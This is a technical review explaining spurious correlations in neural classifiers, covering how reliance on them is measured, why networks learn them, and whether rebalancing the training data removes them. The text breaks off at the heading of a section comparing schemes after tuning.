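# Spurious correlations in trained classifiers and how to remove them

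## What is a spurious correlation, and how is reliance on one measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from labelled examples. Training favours any rule that fits the examples, including rules the designers did not intend. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will get most of them right but misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between grass and "cow" a spurious correlation.

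Chest X-ray classifiers are a well-documented example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested them on new X-rays from both and on others from Indiana. In the training hospitals' data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the two-hospital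 data. Within a single hospital, where that rule is no better than guessing, the network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, though most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The pneumonia classifier could therefore have used the same information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that only the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are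 rough because the set has only 39 pneumonia cases, but a gap of that size is well outside the error bars.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany. The horse seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' involuntary body language.

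### Spurious for which task?

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where the classifier will be used. A core feature determines the label in every setting of interest. If the task is to name the kind of bird in a photograph of a duck on a pond, the duck is the core feature and the pond is spurious. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that the roles would be reversed if the task were to name the habitat. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and water, from those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the duck pictures. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature, but it won't change the fact that ducks spend time on water.

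Statistics has a simpler definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine learning researchers seldom use this definition, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few papers that relied on it in an initial sample of 65. In practice, researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm.

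A correlation can be spurious on one of these grounds but not another. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network trained to find collapsed lungs may detect the tubes instead, and because the treatment is common, the network might do well at many hospitals. It could still fail in an emergency department, where the patients who most need the diagnosis have no tube yet. The correlation with tubes is therefore spurious for an emergency department but fairly harmless for sorting an archive. Age is a less clear case, because Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that it can be causally linked to disease, so a network that uses it may be partly right to do so.

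### Groups and the two accuracies

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model f that minimises the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The spurious attribute appears nowhere in the formula. To bring it into view, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the data into groups. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The correlation holds in the majority groups and fails in the rarer minority groups. An annotation that states an example's group is a group label, and it costs extra work, because somebody has to record the background as well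 as the bird.

If group g makes up a share p_g of the data and the classifier is right on a fraction a_g of it, then

average accuracy = Σ p_g · a_g, and worst-group accuracy = the smallest a_g.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues built to measure reliance on a spurious correlation, has 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background, answering "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images and wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups. Its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. A second classifier that ignores the background and gets 90% of the birds right in each group would score 90% on both measures, but anyone choosing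 by average accuracy would pick the first.

Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Using the background alone would give an average only just over two points lower.

The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background-only classifier would average exactly 50%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the four test accuracies by each group's share of the training set, which brings the classifier's average back to 95%.

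### The standard benchmarks

Most of the literature uses the same four datasets. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest, putting 95% of each kind on its matching background. CelebA consists of celebrity faces; the task is to say whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers produced the data, and their contradictions contain an outsized share of negation words, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" predict the contradiction label. CivilComments consists of online comments that are either toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a gender, race or religion. (Bias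 in Bios, a set of short biographies, comes up later with the work on internal units.)

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give these training counts:

| Benchmark | Label | Training examples, by spurious attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| | waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
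| CelebA | not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
| | blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| CivilComments | not toxic | 148,186 without identity | 90,337 with identity |
| | toxic | 12,731 without identity | 17,784 with identity |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
| | entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |
| | neither | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |

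Some papers swap the Waterbirds labels. For example, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water. In the original description of the dataset, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images, so the swapped labels are wrong. Waterbirds also has some mislabelled birds. CivilComments has two versions, one with the four groups above and one that keeps the identity categories separate, and results on the two are not comparable.

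The attribute predicts the label much better in some of these datasets than in others. In Waterbirds it nearly determines the label. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain one. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a rule based only on gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so a rule based only on identity mentions would likewise be most accurate if it always predicted "not toxic". Poor accuracy on blond men may therefore be partly due to the rarity of blond people in the data, as well as to any use of gender.

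Low worst-group accuracy can be a symptom of reliance on a spurious correlation, but it does not measure that reliance, partly because a classifier can also do badly on a group whose examples are few or hard. Brown and colleagues studied a skin-disease classifier that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients and whose internal activations contained a good deal of information about age. When they varied the amount of that information in the network, the disparity did not systematically change, so reliance on age was probably not the cause.

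Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report that ERM averages 94.8% but gets only 41% on the worst group, blond men. The test set has 180 of them, so the standard error on that 41% is nearly four percentage points. Worst-group accuracy also depends on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group from plain ERM, rather than the 60.0% above, when they chose the training settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A remedy can therefore look very effective or useless depending on which of these two baselines it is compared with.

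### Changing the feature at test time

A more direct test is to change the suspect feature, leave the rest of the input alone and check whether the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, and a heatmap of the pixels behind the "horse" score highlighted the tag. Cutting the tag out lowered the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained on the same collection, but the same kind of analysis showed that this network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border.

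The usual way to test a classifier's reliance on backgrounds is to swap them. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and pasted each onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random one. Accuracy was 6 to 22 points lower on random backgrounds than on same-class ones for the models of the time, a difference they call the BG-gap. The same-class baseline is important because pasting itself lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset fell from 96.2% on the original photographs to 82.3% on same-class backgrounds, and random backgrounds lowered it by only another 6 points. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have more than tripled the apparent reliance.

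Newer models still lose accuracy when an object appears against an unrelated background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, some of them trained on both images and text, on objects pasted into scenes that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy fell in all 35, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best-matched pairs to the worst. They measured relatedness using the final layers of trained classifiers. Scales based on word meanings produced different curves, so the steady decline is specific to visual similarity as classifiers encode it. When the object was removed from the scene, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time, choosing from around a thousand classes.

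All of these tests require that someone suspects a particular feature and can edit it. This is fairly easy for a tag or a background but much harder for a patient's age in an X-ray.

### Decoding the feature from the network

When editing is impractical, researchers often use decoding. They freeze the trained network and record its representation of each input, which is the vector of internal activations it computes. They then train a small model, called a probe, to predict the attribute from that vector. Brown and colleagues tested networks trained only to detect abnormalities on chest X-rays. The probes predicted the patient's age with an average error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

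So the networks had picked up some information about age without being trained to. But being able to decode that information is poor evidence that the networks used it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the task.

Brown and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training some networks on data in which age and the diagnosis (fluid around the lungs) were balanced, and others on data in which patients with the diagnosis were on average 11 years older. They then selected networks from both sets that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied with age by an average of 1.6% per decade in the first set and 47% per decade in the second, a difference that the probe errors did not reflect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats the warning and describes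 a stricter procedure from earlier work, in which researchers remove the decoded information from the representation and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

### Why ordinary held-out data does not reveal the problem

Machine learning practitioners usually set aside a random part of the data before training and test on it afterwards. This catches a network that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a spurious feature, because the held-out data contains the same correlation. In Waterbirds, the minority groups make up 5% of the training data, so the background-only classifier could get every example in both groups wrong and still score about 95% on a random held-out sample. The AUC of 0.931 in the pneumonia study was also measured on held-out data. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the PASCAL VOC competition's organisers and participants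 did not notice the source tags on the horse images for many years.

Group labels on the held-out data allow a worst-group score, but the groups that matter may be tiny. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training images, for example, would contain about 11 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the backgrounds in their validation and test sets, which they could do only because they made the images themselves. They warn that in practice a skewed validation set would make tuning harder and noisier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares remedies with the correlation left in the validation data. If the correlation is perfect, the held-out data contain no minority examples, and only data from another source can expose reliance on it.

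Testing a classifier on data from another hospital may not be enough, because departments within one hospital can also differ in ways a network can detect. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with the colours inverted.

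## Why do networks learn the spurious feature when a better one is available?

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images, so it is unsurprising that networks learn it. It is less clear why they don't then learn to recognize the bird, which would let them classify the other 5% correctly too. Researchers have offered several partly overlapping explanations. Most of the proofs concern linear or very small models, and the evidence from ordinary networks is patchier.

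### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules even when more complex ones fit the data at least as well. It is often cited as the reason large networks work on new data at all. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the idea precisely and examines its drawbacks. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies to the left of zero and the other to the right, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the axis.

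They then made data with 50 coordinates, one of the single-cut kind and 49 of the five-band kind, each of which determined the label on its own. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates across the test examples, which breaks the link between those coordinates and the label. Shuffling the single-cut coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. Networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, a zero with a car or a one with a truck, likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

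In Waterbirds, the spurious feature also predicts the label less accurately than the core feature does. Shah and colleagues tested a similar case by making the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy. The networks still relied only on that coordinate, although any of the other coordinates would have allowed 100% accuracy.

Researchers use these artificial datasets because their features are obvious, whereas the field has no general definition of a feature, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes. In photographs, for example, nobody can count the straight pieces needed to separate a gull from a sparrow. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader notion called availability, which is how easily a network can extract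 a feature from the input. It contrasts this with how well the feature predicts the label. In its experiments, linear models showed almost no bias towards available features, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Availability is hard to measure on photographs. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tried to measure it on the Waterbirds dataset, using an approximation that treats the network as a fixed kernel. It found that the class imbalance acted as a separate shortcut, since always answering "landbird" is right on 77% of the training images. The measure missed shortcuts that the network learned later when several were present.

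Simplicity bias explains what a network learns first, but it may not explain what the network relies on at the end of training. After learning the spurious feature, the network still misclassifies the minority examples, and those errors should push training towards the core feature.

### Counting the exceptions

A large network can get the minority examples right without learning the core feature. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) starts from this point. An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example exactly. Whatever general rule it uses, it can memorise the exceptions by fitting incidental details that occur in no other example. Training error is then zero under any rule, so which rule the model learns depends on the built-in tendencies of the training procedure. Sagawa and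 colleagues hypothesise that these tendencies favour memorising as few examples as possible.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the spurious feature predicts the right label on 900 of them. A network that uses it has to memorise the other 100. If the core feature is hard to make out and gives the wrong label on 20% of the examples, a network that uses it has to memorise 200, so training favours the spurious feature. If the core feature is wrong on only 5%, the network has to memorise just 50, and training favours the core feature. Both networks would score 100% on the training data. The memorised details don't help on new data, so the network that uses the spurious feature gets the minority examples wrong, where that feature points to the wrong label.

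Sagawa and colleagues proved this for linear models. The input has a core coordinate, a spurious coordinate and a large number N of pure noise coordinates. The model predicts the sign of the score w·x. An example with label y, equal to +1 or −1, has margin y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. When some weights w can fit all the examples, gradient training on the usual loss moves towards the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

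Memorising makes w longer. In high dimensions the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w changes the score of that example and hardly any other. Each memorised example therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared length of w. If the spurious coordinate is precise, a model that uses it only has to memorise the minority, and its squared length is at most

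a + b · n_min,

where n_min is the number of minority examples and a and b are constants. If the core coordinate is noisy, a model that uses it has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n examples, and its squared length is at least c · n. When the minority is small enough, the spurious model is shorter. The theorem then puts the error on the worst group at two thirds or more. With no noise coordinates to memorise with, and equal weight on every group, the error can stay below a quarter. The proof needs a majority of at least 99.95%, which is far more lopsided than Waterbirds.

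*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolated the role of memorisation more directly. In its linear set-up, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is larger in scale than the core feature, so the model learns it first. When the inputs had no noise coordinates, the model later shifted to the core feature and correctly classified the minority of examples where the spurious feature and the label disagree. When noise coordinates were included, the model memorised those examples and kept relying on the spurious feature, because no training error remained to correct.

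### What happens when the network gets larger

If memorising is to blame, adding capacity should make the problem worse. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by increasing the width of a ResNet10, a small image network, from 1 to 96. They weighted the groups equally in the loss, so that mistakes on the few blond men counted as much in total as mistakes on the many women. The narrowest network got 12.4% of the worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to over 60%, while the average test error fell. On Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to random combinations of a pretrained network's activations. The worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% in models large enough to fit all the training data.

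To find out which properties of the data cause the harm, they simulated it. Each example had 100 core coordinates, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance σ²_core, and 100 spurious coordinates, equal to the spurious attribute plus noise of variance σ²_spu. The information ratio is

r = σ²_core / σ²_spu,

so a high r means that the spurious feature gives a much clearer reading of its attribute than the core feature gives of the label. With 3,000 examples, a majority fraction of 90% and r = 100, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the error of the large ones levelled off at around 55%. Larger models did harm only when the majority fraction and r were both high. With equal groups, or with the spurious coordinates replaced by noise, the best worst-group result came from a large model. This fits the exceptions argument, in which the majority fraction sets the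 number of exceptions to the spurious rule and σ²_core the number of exceptions to the core rule.

The CelebA result is easy to overgeneralize because it depends on the equal weighting. A small network cannot fit every training example, so the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. A large network fits them all, so the weights lose most of their effect, which is why discarding majority examples can work better than reweighting (see the next section). Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every network size under plain ERM.

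*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested plain ERM on several families of image networks and on BERT, a language model. Larger models never did worse on the worst group. When the networks started from pretrained weights, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Going from a ResNet18 to a ResNet152 cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size made little difference on CelebA. *AGRO* (2022) reports higher worst-group accuracy for larger and better pretrained models on MultiNLI, but average accuracy rose too, and the gap between the two stayed the same. In the synthetic tasks of *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), extra capacity made models more robust, and a harder core task made them less so. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a network relies on the spurious feature. A larger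 network can memorise more, but it may also extract the core feature better, which leaves it fewer exceptions to memorise.

### When the core feature makes no mistakes

In many benchmarks the core feature determines the label. For example, hair colour determines whether somebody is blond. A rule based on a perfect reading of that feature would have no exceptions, so if the exceptions argument is right, networks should always learn it over the spurious one, but they don't always.

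Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that even a linear model can favor the spurious feature over a better one. In their data, one coordinate equals the label exactly, another is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each. It got every training example right, but on new examples it was right about 90% of the time when the spurious feature agreed with the label and only about 30% when it didn't. Shah and colleagues' notion of simplicity cannot explain this, since both features need only a single threshold.

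Puli and colleagues attribute this to the loss. With two classes, cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly, and moves towards the solution whose smallest margin is largest relative to its length. This is the same shortest-w solution as before, and its length depends on the scale of the features as well as on the number of exceptions.

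Suppose there are 1,000 noise coordinates of variance 1 and 10 exceptions to the spurious rule. Using the core coordinate alone takes a weight of 1, so the weight vector has a squared length of 1. The spurious coordinate is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 (squared, 0.01) gives the majority a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. Raising each exception's margin by 2 through its noise vector adds about 0.004 to the squared length, bringing the total to about 0.05. Overlap between the noise vectors increases this somewhat, but it stays well below 1. The spurious rule with its memorised exceptions therefore needs a smaller weight vector than the core rule, which is never wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples, so overparameterisation is not necessary.

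A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a spurious feature gives the majority larger margins than the minority. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four losses that penalise large margins, for instance by adding a multiple of the squared score to the cross-entropy. All four raised worst-group accuracy in ordinary networks, from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 67.8–69.9% on CivilComments. They did so without group labels in training. However, these figures are averages over only two runs, and the CelebA baseline had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The proof that equal margins force a model to use the core feature also covers only linear models with fewer weights than examples. Margin growth may also explain why tuning helps plain ERM so much. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and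 strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, keep the margins from growing.

### How far the explanations reach

More recent work has tried to extend these arguments to networks that learn their own features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state the rule plus the bits needed for whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The first part is fixed, and the second grows with the data. In the example with 1,000 training examples, suppose the core rule leaves 50 exceptions and the spurious rule leaves 100, and stating the core rule takes an extra 200 exceptions' worth of bits. The core rule then needs 250 exceptions' worth of bits, against 100 for the spurious rule. At 4,000 examples both need 400, and beyond that the core rule gives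 the shorter description.

Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was below or above 5 and the colour was spurious. They estimated how complex each rule was from the number of examples a network needs to learn it, then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch features. Across all settings, the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976. In some settings, more data did harm. When the images carried complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks used the digit at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples. The theory assumes that features are cleanly separate and that networks switch suddenly, whereas the real networks switched gradually. It has not been tested on photographs.

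Recent work partly answers whether simplicity bias outlasts the start of training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found in experiments that a simpler or more strongly correlated spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and ordinary gradient training. In that model, the label depends on whether two coordinates differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third coordinate, the spurious feature, matches the label in all but a minority share λ of the examples.

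Both features grow exponentially at first, but with d coordinates the spurious one has a head start of roughly √d. It soon gives the majority examples large margins, which slows learning of the core feature because an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. At a margin of 5, this influence is about 75 times weaker than at zero. The majority examples then contribute almost nothing to learning, and there are too few minority examples to compensate. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, even when there is enough data to learn the core feature if it were the only one. The network sees fresh examples at every step, so memorisation plays no part.

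The outcome can be different when the minority share λ is fixed. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough λ, the network learned the core feature later in training but also kept the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for a simplified single unit, in which the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ). By that formula, cutting the minority from 5% to 1% makes the growth about three times slower. A network that relies on the background may therefore not have trained for long enough, provided it hasn't already memorised the minority.

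Whether deep networks memorise their minority examples is less certain. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test for this in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Zeroing up to three of the channels to which the loss was most sensitive changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on a minority group and by at most 2.2 points on the majority groups, while test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable. This would be expected if a few channels held memorised examples. But the 12 points amount to 22 images, and even in training the network classified only 48% of the landbirds on water correctly. It therefore did badly on the minority without reaching the zero training error that the exceptions argument describes.

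Excess capacity may also matter in ways other than memorisation. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With more examples than weights and no penalty, the model on average learns no reliance on the spurious feature. Adding a penalty creates reliance, and under their assumptions the penalty that minimises ordinary test error falls in a range where reliance is still rising. Tuning for test error therefore produces a model with some reliance. They also proved that a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer behaves like penalised regression even without an added penalty. The strength of this implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the units are. A standard choice of unit produced clear reliance, and a nearly linear one produced almost none. Because the first layer is never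 trained, the result is weak evidence about how a trained network learns its features.

Simplicity bias also depends on the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a test on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch that revealed the class. When the colours were swapped at test time, a small network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method, got 66.6% right, and one trained with Adam, a popular variant, got 86%. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features more evenly. Networks trained with Muon relied less on a bright spurious pixel, but SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and the bias favoured it.

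Far larger systems show similar behaviour. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a model that answers questions about videos, before and after further training on a particular task. On one benchmark, this training raised the model's accuracy without the video by 17.0 points but left its accuracy with the video unchanged, so the model was guessing more from the question and using the video less. On another, the video helped the model more after training than before, and the shortcut also developed. None of the theories above predicts which of these outcomes will occur in a model of this size.

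## Does rebalancing the training data remove the reliance?

If a network learns the background because it matches the bird in 95% of the training images, an obvious remedy is to train on data in which the two don't match so often. Two ways to do this without collecting new images are subsampling and reweighting. Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger sets until all are the same size. Reweighting keeps every example but gives those in the smaller sets more influence, either by drawing them more often during training or by multiplying their loss. Both methods can balance the classes, which requires only the ordinary labels, or the groups, which also requires group labels.

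On Waterbirds, the four schemes give the network the following data:

| Scheme | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Subsampling by class | about 1,057 | about 56 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Subsampling by group | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Reweighting by class (share of draws) | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
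| Reweighting by group (share of draws) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Balancing the classes leaves the spurious correlation almost unchanged, since the background still matches the bird 95% of the time. It only stops "landbird" from being the better default guess. Balancing the groups makes the background useless for predicting the bird, because each background then has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

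Both ways of balancing the groups have drawbacks. Subsampling discards all but 224 of the 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps them all but draws each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. One epoch of 4,795 draws therefore includes each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 21 times.

### Why weights lose their effect

As the previous section noted, weights lose most of their effect in a network large enough to fit every training example. The cross-entropy loss shows why. Late in training all the margins are large, and the loss of an example with margin m is then close to e^(−m). Multiplying that by a weight v gives

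v · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log v)),

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by log v. For a weight of 62, that is about 4.1. The shift is important while margins are around 5, but training keeps enlarging the margins and the shift stays the same. In the limit, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, a linear model reaches the same shortest-w solution with or without weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, checked whether this happens in ordinary networks. They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to how often it gave that answer. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test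 image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some disagreement, but the weights clearly made little difference.

The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the most extreme weights kept influencing BERT for over 100 epochs, while practitioners usually train it on a new task for only three or four. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) likewise notes that reweighting can help when training ends early, even though it doesn't change the final solution.

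A penalty on large network weights also restores some of the effect, because it keeps the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the influence of the example weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which nobody has a principled way to set. The penalty may also have to be strong. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves, for regression with squared error, that linear models and sufficiently wide networks converge to the ERM solution under any weighting that reaches zero training error. This includes the changing weights of Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss (see the next section). A penalty changes the outcome only if it makes the fit to the training data significantly worse.

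The effect of reweighting also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations of the failure in neural networks all used losses that shrink exponentially with the margin, as cross-entropy does. If the loss shrinks like 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 62 rescales the margin rather than shifting it, so its effect need not fade as margins grow.

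### Why discarding data works better

Discarding an example removes it from the set the model has to fit, which changes the solution however long training lasts. By the exceptions argument, this can favour the core feature. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples, the spurious rule had 100 exceptions and the core rule had 200. Discarding 800 of the 900 majority examples leaves all 100 exceptions to the spurious rule but only 40 to the core rule, which is wrong on 20% of the remaining 200 examples.

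Sagawa and colleagues tested rebalancing on CelebA, where group subsampling keeps 1,387 images per group, or 3.4% of the data in total. A large network trained on this subset had an error of 15.1% on the worst group and 11.1% on average. The best reweighted network, which was the smallest one, used all the data and had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Making the network larger lowered both errors with subsampling but raised the worst-group error with reweighting.

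A second explanation is that class imbalance shifts the classifier's boundary, which can happen without memorisation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers that separate the training data with the largest possible margin. With a single input feature, such a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A larger class tends to contain more extreme examples, so its closest example tends to lie nearer the other class. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. If one class has 1,000 examples and the other 100, the boundary therefore shifts about a third of a standard deviation towards the smaller class, and more of that class falls on the wrong side. Cutting the larger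 class to 100 examples removes the shift.

When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts, and balancing the groups corrects the tilt. None of this happens if the data have no tails. When values are spread evenly over a fixed range, a small sample comes almost as close to the edge of the range as a large one, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data then makes no difference. The proofs assume linear classifiers and separable data, so they suggest a mechanism for deep networks but don't establish it.

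### How the schemes compare after tuning

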